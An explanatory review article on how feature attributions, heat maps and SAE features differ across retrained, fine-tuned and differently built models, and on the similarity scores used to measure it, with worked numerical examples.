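# Consistency of Explanations Across Model Sizes and Versions

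## Explanations, model versions and what "consistent" can mean

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is an account of why the model produced it. Large neural networks contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build separate methods to explain outputs, for example by ranking the words or pixels that mattered most. Meanwhile, developers retrain models on newer data, fine-tune them (continue the training on a narrower task), prune them to save memory and release them in several sizes. People who checked an explanation on one version often assume that it still holds for the next.

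A chest X-ray classifier might correctly label an image as COVID-19 pneumonia, with a heat map highlighting hazy patches in both lungs. After fine-tuning, its accuracy holds and the image gets the same label, but the heat map highlights another part of the lung. Elangovan and Ting (2026) describe a case like this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, before measuring such shifts on real X-rays, and ask whether the model or the method changed. The fine-tuned model may rely on different evidence, or it may rely on the same evidence while the heat map changes for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. The two heat maps alone are not enough to tell which happened, and so whether to re-examine the model or stop trusting the heat map.

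### Three kinds of explanation

The most studied kind of explanation is the feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input feature contributed to one output. If a model classifies a film review as positive, the word "superb" might get +0.6 and the word "dull" −0.3. The X-ray heat map is also a feature attribution, with patches of the image as its features. In a self-explanation, a language model writes reasons for its own answer. A model asked whether a tenant may leave in March might answer no and add that the contract requires three months' notice. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts of a model that produced the output. One form is the circuit, a small subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces its behaviour on one task. For example, a few components pick out "Mary" as the next name in a sentence that has mentioned Mary once and John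 twice.

Research on evaluating explanations has focused mostly on feature attributions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Of these, 25 can be used on feature attributions, but the review found only 2 that had been applied to natural-language explanations.

LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out image patches, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A feature's attribution is the average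 change in the output when that feature is added to a set of other features, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Software usually estimates this average from a sample of those orders.

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM need access to the network itself because they use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as an input or activation changes. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from an empty baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input and computes the gradient for each feature at each step. A feature's attribution is its average gradient times the difference between its real and baseline values, and the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in a late layer of an image network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its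 activations, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. It then stretches the result over the image as a heat map.

*CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) enlarges the final layer's grid to 224 by 224 pixels to produce its heat maps, and in a network of this type that grid has only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell draws on a wide region of the image, so fine-tuning could shift a piece of evidence to a different cell. The heat map would then move even though the output still depended on the same pixels.

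### Four comparisons, two names

E(f, x) denotes the explanation that method E gives of model f's output on input x. One can compare explanations across methods, models, inputs, or repeated runs with all three fixed. Researchers have used "stability" and "consistency" to describe agreement in all of these comparisons.

LIME and sampled SHAP involve randomness, so rerunning them can produce different explanations. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this variation as the average L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences across features) between a first explanation and its repeats. Across six methods and three tabular datasets, only MAPLE, a method related to LIME, often showed large distances. This randomness also affects the other comparisons, because LIME explanations will differ slightly even between two identical copies of a model.

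Input stability is how little an explanation of one model changes when the input changes slightly. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that the common preference for more stability presumes the model treats both inputs alike, and that the explanation should differ where the model's behaviour differs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then jittered a point slightly. Every jittered copy kept its label, but the network's internal representation of some copies lay far from that of the original and near those of the opposite class.

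Different explainers can also produce conflicting explanations for the same model and input. Elangovan and Ting cite a study in which 84% of practitioners had encountered such conflicts. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so their results may differ even when both are faithful to the model.

The X-ray case belongs to none of these, because the explainer and the image stay fixed while the model changes. It concerns cross-model consistency, which is how similar two models' explanations are on the same inputs. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) studied this in *Agree to Disagree* for networks that differed only in incidental details of training, such as the random seed.

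| Compared | What differs | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| E(f, x) and a rerun | Chance inside the explainer | "Consistency" for Dai and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues |
| E(f, x) and E(f, x′) | The input | Input stability; "stability" for Dai and colleagues, "continuity" for Dembinsky and colleagues |
| E₁(f, x) and E₂(f, x) | The explainer | The disagreement problem; "incompatible explanations" for Bove and colleagues |
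| E(f₁, x) and E(f₂, x) | The model | Cross-model consistency; "consistency" for Watson and colleagues |

A good result in one row is not evidence of a good result in another. For instance, Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so it gives the same heat map every time on a fixed model, but we can't infer from this whether the map will change after the model is updated.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

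An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what drives the model's output, and its plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect a metal token that radiologists place in the image. The token identified the hospital, which was a useful clue because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, and the model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.773 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist would find a heat map centred on the token absurd and one centred on the lungs sensible, but only the first would be faithful.

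An odd-looking heat map may therefore come from a flawed model explained accurately or a sound model explained inaccurately. A sensible-looking one may come from a sound model and a sound explainer, or from a flawed model and a flawed explainer whose errors happen to cancel out. Dembinsky and colleagues describe these four cases and conclude that judging by eye gives the right verdict only when model and explainer are both sound. Comparing two versions side by side does not help much, since a pair of plausible heat maps is open to the same doubt.

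For this reason, some comparisons of versions score faithfulness separately. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps before and after pruning by the overlap between their most salient 20% of pixels. It also masks the salient regions of each image in 20 steps and records, separately for each model, how far confidence falls. Such tests have their own problems, but they address faithfulness, which overlap cannot measure.

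### When an explanation ought to change

A model's mechanism here means the way it gets from an input to its output. An update may change the mechanism, the explanation, both, or neither.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism stays the same** | Warranted agreement | False alarm |
| **Mechanism changes** | Missed change | Warranted change |

*ReasonX* (2026) gives a clear example of warranted change. To imitate retraining on new data, it splits a dataset on personal income into two halves and trains a shallow decision tree, a series of readable yes-or-no questions, on each. Some of the rules for what would have to differ about a person to change the prediction held under the first tree but did not fully hold under the second. For a missed change, Elangovan and Ting cite 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues on guided backpropagation, a heat-map method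 that behaves like an edge detector. Its map does not depend on the model's learned numbers, so it would stay the same even if the model were replaced. False alarms include the reruns of LIME and the shifting Grad-CAM cell.

A similarity score between two explanations shows how much the explanations differ, but not whether the mechanism changed between the models. Even when the explanations and the mechanism both stay the same or both change, the explanations can be wrong. An explainer can make the same error for both models, or its explanation can change with the mechanism and still point to the wrong features.

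Consistency is therefore not good in itself, as a small example shows. Suppose a forecasting model receives the temperature twice, once from a Celsius feed (x₁) and once from a Fahrenheit feed (x₂), both rescaled so that they are always equal. Version A outputs x₁ and version B outputs x₂. Their outputs coincide on every input in the data, but if the Fahrenheit feed breaks, only version B fails. When both feeds read 1, a faithful attribution, measured from a baseline of zero, is (1, 0) for version A and (0, 1) for version B. An explainer that gave (½, ½) for both would be consistent but wrong about which feed each version uses. Some variants of SHAP do give (½, ½) here, because they fill in a missing feature with the value that the remaining one implies.

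*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of units to argue for more consistency. It says that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. This is right if the question is whether temperature or humidity drove the forecast, but wrong if the question is which feed an engineer must not switch off. Whether the mechanism "changed" depends on how finely one describes it, so anyone comparing two versions has to choose a level of detail before computing a score.

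Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption that "different models should all follow the same reasoning", although several earlier frameworks list similar explanations across models as a merit. They cite the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and work by Anders and colleagues showing that two models with the same predictions can have radically different inner workings. However, their continuity criterion still requires explanations to be resilient to small changes in the model as well as in the input, partly because someone can hide a model's bias by adjusting its weights so that the explanation changes but the predictions barely do.

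Watson and colleagues first argue that users do not expect an incremental update to change a model's explanations, and will trust the model less if it does. Their stronger argument is that a medical model should capture the causal links that doctors know, which do not depend on a random seed. If the explanations change with the seed, the model may be relying on spurious correlations.

Sengupta and colleagues turn the user's expectation into an axiom: explanations should remain stable across retraining or updates that change predictions only a little. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. The formal version of the axiom gives shrinking differences between the models' *parameters* as its example. Stable explanations are much safer to expect under that condition than when only the predictions are similar,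 since versions A and B have identical predictions and nothing else in common. The index also covers retraining with a new seed, which doesn't guarantee that the parameters end up close. An explainer that returned the same heat map for every model would have Δ = 0 and a perfect score of 1, which is presumably why Sengupta and colleagues offer the index as a complement to faithfulness and not a replacement.

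The two sides disagree less than it appears. The criticism in *Agree to Disagree* is fundamentally about models, because if faithful explanations change with the seed, the fault lies in the training, and a smoother explainer would only hide it. Users may reasonably want successive versions to decide on the same grounds, but they cannot reasonably want the explanations to match when the grounds differ.

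A fairer score could adapt Agarwal and colleagues' measure of input stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal representation. This allows the explanation to change as much as the model does. The method is harder to apply between two model versions. Agarwal and colleagues compare representations from a single network, which can be subtracted from each other, but when two networks are trained separately, a given unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

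## Scoring how alike two explanations are

Most comparisons of two versions score only their explanations, not the networks' internals. For feature attributions, one version gives the numbers a₁ to aₙ and the other gives b₁ to bₙ, with the features in the same order, and a score reduces the two lists to one number. This always discards information, and the common scores differ mainly in what they leave out.

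| Score | Formula | Range | What it misses | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Features in both top-k lists ÷ k | 0 to 1 | Order within the top k, everything below it, signs | Short lists of reasons |
| Jaccard overlap | Size of S ∩ T ÷ size of S ∪ T, for sets S and T | 0 to 1 | Order and magnitude | Sets of words, circuit parts or SAE features |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ n(n² − 1), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks | −1 to 1 | Magnitude | Tables with few columns, all of them relevant |
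| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (‖a‖‖b‖) | −1 to 1 | Overall scale, changes among small features | The balance among the largest attributions |
| Pearson r² | Square of the cosine after subtracting each list's mean | 0 to 1 | Scale, constant offsets, reversal of all signs | How well a straight line maps one list to the other |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Jaccard overlap of the pixels above a threshold | 0 to 1 | Where the peaks lie inside the masks | Compact heat maps |
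| SAE feature matching | Share of one-to-one pairs with absolute cosine above a cut-off | 0 to 1 | Whether matched features have the same effect | SAEs trained on the same activations |

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the list as a vector, √(Σaᵢ²). Spearman's formula in this form assumes no ties.

### Five features by hand

Two versions of a hypothetical credit model use the same five inputs: income, debts, savings, time in job and postcode. For one applicant, version A's attributions are (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04) and version B's are (0.60, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.20). Income has by far the largest attribution in both, but the other four inputs are in reverse order, so postcode moves from last to second.

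For the cosine, the products of matching entries add up to 0.36 + 0.008 + 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.388, and income accounts for 0.36 of that. Each list has a squared length of 0.4152, so the cosine is 0.388 ÷ 0.4152 = 0.93. Subtracting the mean of 0.20 from every entry and repeating the calculation gives a Pearson's r of 0.188 ÷ 0.2152 = 0.87, or 0.76 when squared.

The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in version A and 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 in version B. Their squared differences add up to 20, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. The top two features are income and debts in one version and income and postcode in the other, so the overlap is one in two. The Jaccard overlap is one in three, because the two sets share one of their three distinct features.

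The fairest summary number depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model decides mostly on income, the versions agree and 0.93 is reasonable. But 0.93 would badly mislead someone who worries that the model is using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

Pearson and Spearman also differ in real comparisons. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how internal features of an image-generating model influence one another, and compares the predicted influences with the observed changes. For the part of the model that processes text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 and the median Spearman correlation only 0.56. Predictions matched observations closely for the strong influences, which kept Pearson high, but noise largely determined the order among pairs with similar predicted influence, which lowered Spearman.

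A low Spearman correlation can mislead too. Suppose two versions agree exactly on the five most important words of a 100-word text, and the other 95 words have attributions so close to zero that their order is random. The correlation would average about 0.14, even though the versions agree on all the words that matter.

### How far down the list to look

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations. The set of top features was the most critical information for 21 of them, and they typically looked at the first 5 to 10. The order of the top features mattered to 18, and signs mattered to 19. A correlation over the whole list therefore includes many features that these users typically don't look at.

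Their stricter versions of top-k overlap count a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, the same sign, or both. The choice of k also needs care. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, they used the top 5 of 7 features. Any two sets of 5 out of 7 share at least 3, so the overlap could not fall below 0.6, and pairs of random lists would average 0.71.

Rank-biased overlap is a compromise between top-k overlap and whole-list correlation. It compares the first entries of both lists, then the first two, and so on, giving more weight to the early comparisons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score for lists of n features as (1 − p)Σp^(ℓ−1)A_ℓ + pⁿ, where A_ℓ is the share of the first ℓ entries that the lists have in common and p is 1 − 1/n. The two credit explanations score 0.81. This is high partly because complete lists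 always contain the same features by the end. With five features, even a fully reversed order scores 0.53.

Researchers can easily discard the signs of attributions by accident when comparing explanations. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute attribution before computing Spearman correlation, a common choice. If the attribution for bankruptcy then changes from −0.5 to +0.5, bankruptcy goes from a reason against a loan to a reason for it, but its rank stays the same. Pearson r² has a related problem because it equals 1 both for identical lists and for exactly opposite ones. Reporting r instead of r² avoids this.

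For images, the unit of comparison matters as much as the formula. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k scores meaningless on single pixels, so they used them only on superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME and a variant of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across superpixels, while two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a rank correlation of 0.001. Because the methods also differed, these results don't show how much of the gap comes from the units. But a rank correlation over thousands of pixels probably depends more on how the unimportant pixels are ranked than on how the important ones are.

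### Scale, offsets and small shifts

Cosine similarity depends on the direction of two vectors, not their length. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) chose it so that rescaling all the attributions would not count as a change in the model's reasons. That is sensible when two versions produce outputs on different scales. But cosine similarity tends to be high whenever all the attributions are positive. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

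Pearson correlation removes this inflation by subtracting the mean, so a constant offset doesn't change it. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert) shows this with hand-made explanations. Adding a constant to every word's relevance in one explanation and subtracting it in the other leaves the correlation the same.

Their alternative is a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average explanation's variance across words, and the noise is the variance across models, averaged over words. The offset affects this ratio. However, if two models swap values for some words, the ratio stays the same even though the models now rank the words quite differently. They recommend correlation for broad comparisons and a plot of each word's spread for individual texts.

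Watson and colleagues consider cosine similarity not sensitive enough to detect the small changes they were looking for, so they train a classifier to guess which of two models an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency score is 1 − 2|M − 0.5|, which is 1 when the classifier performs at chance and 0 when it is always right. For two digit-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, which gives a consistency score of 0.05.

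The score used by Watson and colleagues measures how detectable a difference between explanations is, not how large it is. A tiny shift in the same direction on every image would be enough for a score near 0. The score also relies on accuracy on the training data, and a linear classifier with more features than examples can usually separate even two sets of pure noise. It would be better to measure accuracy on explanations the classifier has not seen.

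### Heat maps and thresholds

Scoring heat maps by IoU requires first turning each map into a mask by applying a threshold. Elangovan and Ting scale each map from 0 to 1 and keep every pixel above 0.2. With such a low threshold, a diffuse map yields a mask that covers much of the image, and two large masks overlap almost wherever they fall.

The IoU of two maps can depend heavily on the threshold used to turn them into masks. Suppose one map of a ten-pixel strip is (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), and a second has the first eight values in reverse order, so its peak lies near the other end. At a threshold of 0.2, both masks contain the first eight pixels and the IoU is 1. At 0.6, the first mask contains the first two pixels, the second contains the seventh and eighth, and the IoU is 0. Pearson's r, which doesn't use a threshold, is 0.11. If two masks each cover a share p of an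 image at random, their expected IoU is roughly p ÷ (2 − p), which is 0.67 for masks covering 80% and 0.05 for masks covering 10%.

Elangovan and Ting's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. They compared heat maps before and after fine-tuning for three networks. With the heat-map method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest IoU (0.78) and the lowest Pearson correlation (0.22), while ResNet50V2 had the lowest IoU (0.52) and the highest correlation (0.40). With Grad-CAM++, the ranking by correlation was again the reverse of the ranking by IoU. Diffuse maps would produce this pattern, but the averages aren't enough to confirm that they were the cause, and the correlations varied widely between images.

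Keeping a fixed share of the pixels, such as the most salient 20%, makes both masks the same size and removes this inflation. But it still marks 20% of an image as salient even when the model used far less.

Averaging several IoUs hides which part of an explanation changed. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) scores fine-tuning by the mean of three IoUs, for the region of inputs, the set of features and the region of outputs that an explanation covers. Conservative fine-tuning scored 0.733, medium 0.573 and aggressive 0.586. The mean alone doesn't show which of the three IoUs made medium fine-tuning score slightly lower than aggressive.

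### Matching SAE features

Feature 12 of one SAE has no connection to feature 12 of another, so a comparison has to pair the features first. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations when active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) computes the absolute cosine similarity between every decoder vector in one SAE and every decoder vector in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

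The loose count includes every feature whose best partner has a cosine similarity above 0.7, so two features can share a partner. The strict count also uses encoder vectors, which determine when a feature becomes active. It pairs features one-to-one by encoder and again by decoder, and includes a feature only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are above 0.7. For one SAE setup trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, the loose count was 48% and the strict count was 1.7%.

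The shared fraction also depends on how many features are in use. On a small language model, a penalty on large weights raised the strictly shared fraction from under 2% to about 35% of the features still in use, but it left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features in use at the setting examined most closely. The number of strictly shared features therefore rose from fewer than 330 to around 600, a smaller improvement than the percentages suggest.

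Similarity scores also have to allow for chance. Jedryszek and Crook give the average absolute cosine between random vectors in a 512-dimensional space as about 0.035. For a best-partner score, the fairer baseline is the best match among 16,384 random partners, which reaches roughly 0.18.

Cosine matching works only when both SAEs are trained on the same activation space, as when they differ only in their random seed. A larger model's activation vectors usually have more dimensions, and cosine similarity is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions. Even when the number of dimensions is the same, separately trained models may represent the same concept with different directions. Researchers can instead pair features by the texts that activate them.

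Explanations from the same SAE share feature labels, so Jaccard overlap is enough to compare them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used it to compare the top 100 features chosen by three selection rules. The three sets largely overlapped, and none contained a genuine reasoning feature.

### From two versions to a series

Developers often have a series of checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) or releases. For this case Sengupta and colleagues apply their reliability index, 1 ÷ (1 + Δ), to successive checkpoints and call the result ERI-M, the model-evolution score. Let A₁ to A_K be the explanations of one input at K successive checkpoints and d a distance between explanations. Then

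Δ = [d(A₁, A₂) + d(A₂, A₃) + … + d(A_{K−1}, A_K)] ÷ (K − 1)

The score is 1 if nothing changes and approaches 0 as the average step grows.

ERI-M uses the average change between consecutive checkpoints, so it can be high even when the total change is large. Suppose the credit model's explanation moves from version A's list to version B's in ten equal steps. The total L1 distance is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.40, so each step is 0.04 and ERI-M is 1 ÷ 1.04 = 0.96. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71. With 100 equal steps along the same path, ERI-M rises to 0.996, so a team can improve its score just by saving checkpoints more often.

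If d obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the first-to-last distance can reach (K − 1)Δ but not exceed it. Sengupta and colleagues assume the inequality in their proofs, but in experiments they also allow cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), which does not obey it. If an explanation rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten steps of 9 degrees, each step has a cosine distance of 0.012. This gives an ERI-M of 0.99, even though all the importance has moved from one feature to the other.

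Comparing only the first and last explanations has the opposite weakness. If an explanation changes a lot and then reverts, this comparison shows no change, while comparing consecutive explanations does. Reporting both requires computing one extra distance.

An ERI-M value is also hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used to calculate it. Sengupta and colleagues list L1 and mean absolute difference as options, and the second is the first divided by the number of features. For versions A and B, ERI-M is 0.71 with L1 and 0.93 with mean absolute difference. Their preprint also reports a drift of −0.2885 for SHAP on one dataset, but a distance cannot be negative, so its published figures need checking before anyone uses them as a benchmark.

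Models retrained with different seeds have no natural order, but listing them in a different order would change ERI-M. Comparing every pair avoids this problem but takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 models. Bogaert and colleagues reduce the work by correlating each model's explanation with the mean explanation of a set of models that excludes it. They apply the Fisher transformation, ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), to each correlation r, average the results and convert the average back, which also yields a confidence interval. This shortcut can hide a split among the models. If half the models give one explanation and the other half give an uncorrelated one that varies by the same amount across words, every model correlates at about 0.71 with the overall mean.

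### Choosing a score before seeing results

A researcher who computes every score and then picks one could report the credit example as 0.93 or as 0. The safest approach is to choose the score beforehand, based on the decision the comparison is meant to support. If a bank shows customers three reasons, top-3 overlap with signs is the natural score. If an engineer wants to know whether a new version still relies mainly on one sensor, cosine may be enough.

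It helps to report a second score that detects changes the first one misses. *MCIR* (2026) reports disagreement over the complete ranking separately from Jaccard disagreement on the top K, so a reader can tell whether a change is at the top of the list or lower down. A second score of the same kind adds little. Sengupta and colleagues found that switching between Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance hardly changed how explainers ranked by reliability (Spearman correlation of at least 0.92), but none of those distances is based on ranks.

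A comparison should fix its settings as well as its formula. These settings include k, the treatment of signs and ties, the unit of comparison and any threshold. *CLARiTy* (2025), which locates disease in chest X-rays, uses validation images to tune how maps are converted to regions, freezes that step before the test and reports results at several IoU thresholds. The same procedure would suit a comparison of model versions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) computes the score for each input and then averages the scores. This would also suit a comparison of versions, because averaging the explanations first lets opposite changes cancel out.

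A score also needs reference points. Hwang and colleagues generate random attributions and randomly perturbed rankings, then use the typical distances among them as a scale for judging distances between real explanations. Another quick check is to alter an explanation by hand, for instance by moving postcode from last place to second, and see how far the candidate score falls. Watson and colleagues choose a score only if it is sensitive to the changes of interest, and a made-up change can test this before anyone looks at the new version's explanations.

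## How much explanations differ between equally good models

Suppose two models score inputs with two features, a and b, that each average zero over the data. Model 1 computes 2a + b, model 2 computes a + 2b, and both predict yes when the score is above zero. For the input (1, 1), both give a score of 3 and predict yes. In a linear model, SHAP gives each feature its weight times its difference from the average, so the attributions are (2, 1) for model 1 and (1, 2) for model 2. Each explanation is correct for its model, but the top feature differs and the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible.

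If a and b nearly always rise and fall together in the training data, both models fit it about equally well, and chance details of training may determine which one a run produces. A developer who shipped model 1 last year and model 2 this year could blame the update for a change that rerunning the old training script might also have caused. To rule this out, the developer needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much explanations already differ between reruns of the explainer or retrainings of the same model.

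Models 1 and 2 are prediction-equivalent on (1, 1), because they give it the same label. They differ on (1, −1), with scores of 1 and −1. If a and b were independent and normally distributed, the two models would disagree on about a fifth of all inputs. So models that agree on the inputs used in a comparison can still be quite different functions.

### Rerun, retrain, compare pairs

The easiest check is to explain one model several times on the same inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) did this for two versions of SHAP. TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for decision trees, gave the same result in all ten runs. KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, had a variance of 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between different models. Randomness in the explainer therefore accounted for little of the disagreement between models, though this may not hold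 with fewer samples or more features.

The second step is to retrain the old version with new seeds, changing nothing else. The seed usually sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples and which units dropout switches off. Bogaert and colleagues trained a French language model 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate models, after checking that the best and worst of these did not differ significantly in accuracy, and compared explanations only on texts that all 100 classified alike. Without these two filters, some of the disagreement would come from bad training runs or different answers. The second filter also removes the hardest inputs, so the resulting floor on disagreement is probably too low for borderline cases.

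Their results also show that the floor depends on how much of the model is trained. When they trained only the final classification layer, the seven-word explanations of one short text drew on 10 different words across all 100 seeds. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the explanations drew on most of the text's words. Teams working with large language models often have the budget to repeat only fine-tuning, so the floor they measure leaves out any variation from pretraining.

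The last step is to compare pairs of models. Five retrainings of each version give 10 old–old pairs, 10 new–new pairs and 25 old–new pairs. If old–new pairs have an average correlation of 0.60 and old–old and new–new pairs average 0.62, the update has changed the explanations little more than a new seed would. If the same-version pairs average 0.90 and the old–new average is still 0.60, the update has changed the explanations well beyond the effect of a new seed.

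The 45 pairs share models, so treating them as independent results would overstate the evidence. A safer test shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the ten models and recomputes the gap each time. There are 126 ways to split ten models into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. With three retrainings of each version, there are only 10 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect.

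### What a new seed does

Watson and colleagues retrained several kinds of model on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate. They measured the consistency of the models' explanations with a score that is 0 when a classifier can always identify which of two models an explanation came from. The score was between 0 and 0.07 for the SHAP explanations of five single neural networks. It was 0.94 for a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, so changing the seed has little effect. For DenseNet-121, a neural network they trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the score was 0.33, which means the classifier identified the right model about 83% of the time.

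These scores show that the explanations differ, but not by how much. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained 500 neural networks per tabular dataset with different seeds, and another 500 with one training example changed. They explained each network's predictions with saliency maps, which are the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. They then drew 24 networks at a time and compared all 276 pairs by the overlap of their top five features. For reference, they also computed the overlap between explanations of different inputs in the same model.

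| Dataset | Different inputs, same model | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Explanations of the same applicant from two German Credit models shared little more than one of their top five features (an overlap of 0.27, or 1.35 features). This was barely more than the overlap between one model's explanations of two different applicants. On Adult, an income dataset, explanations from two models shared about four of the five.

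German Credit is an extreme case, with only 800 training examples. For 57% of its test applicants, the 24 models did not all give the same label. The averages appear to include those applicants, so some of the disagreement between explanations may come from models that reached different decisions. Gradients also describe the response to a tiny change in the input, and other explainers could be more consistent. The wide range across datasets is a good reason not to use a noise floor from another study.

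Black and colleagues also prove that a classifier's labels place almost no constraint on its gradients. Given any yes-or-no classifier and any unrelated bounded, smooth function g, they add a constant to g that lifts it above zero wherever the classifier outputs yes, and subtract one that pushes it below zero wherever the classifier outputs no. The new function gives the same labels as the classifier. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so its gradients are those of g everywhere except in a thin strip along the decision boundary. The proof shows that such models can exist, and the retraining results suggest how often ordinary training produces models that agree on labels but differ in gradients.

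### Trees, linear models and 24 datasets

Updates sometimes replace one kind of model with another, such as a logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees. Thackshanaramana studied this on 24 tabular datasets, training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each with three seeds. All five models agreed on 68.3% of test inputs on average. The study compared SHAP attributions between every pair of models on those inputs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

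Spearman correlation fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 55.6% of tree–linear pairs, which implies roughly 22% for tree–tree pairs. Most of the correlations below 0.5 therefore came from tree–linear pairs.

On the Adult data, XGBoost (a widely used tree ensemble) mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked years of education, sex and age highest. For 199 of 200 people to whom both models gave the same label, the top three features differed in at least one place. A fairness audit based only on top features would flag sex in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost. Both results could be correct, because the two models may use sex to different degrees.

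A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Pair | Average Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that differences in model class cause the disagreement. This fits the results for trees and linear models fairly well. For neural networks, though, the average correlation with models of another class was only 0.04 lower than with other neural networks, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the account.

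The paper's central experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Two XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. The paper takes this as proof that training noise contributes nothing. But the main study used XGBoost's default settings, which do not sample rows or columns at random. A new seed therefore most likely produces the same model again, which would explain a correlation of 1.000 with no spread. Measuring the noise floor for XGBoost would require random subsampling or resampled training data.

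The explainer also differed between models, with TreeSHAP used for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. These methods can handle correlated features differently and explain outputs on different scales. In a check on five datasets that used LIME for every model, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear fits, which make all models look more alike. That is plausible, but part of the reduction may also have come from using the same explainer throughout. Running KernelSHAP on all five models with the same settings would help separate these two effects.

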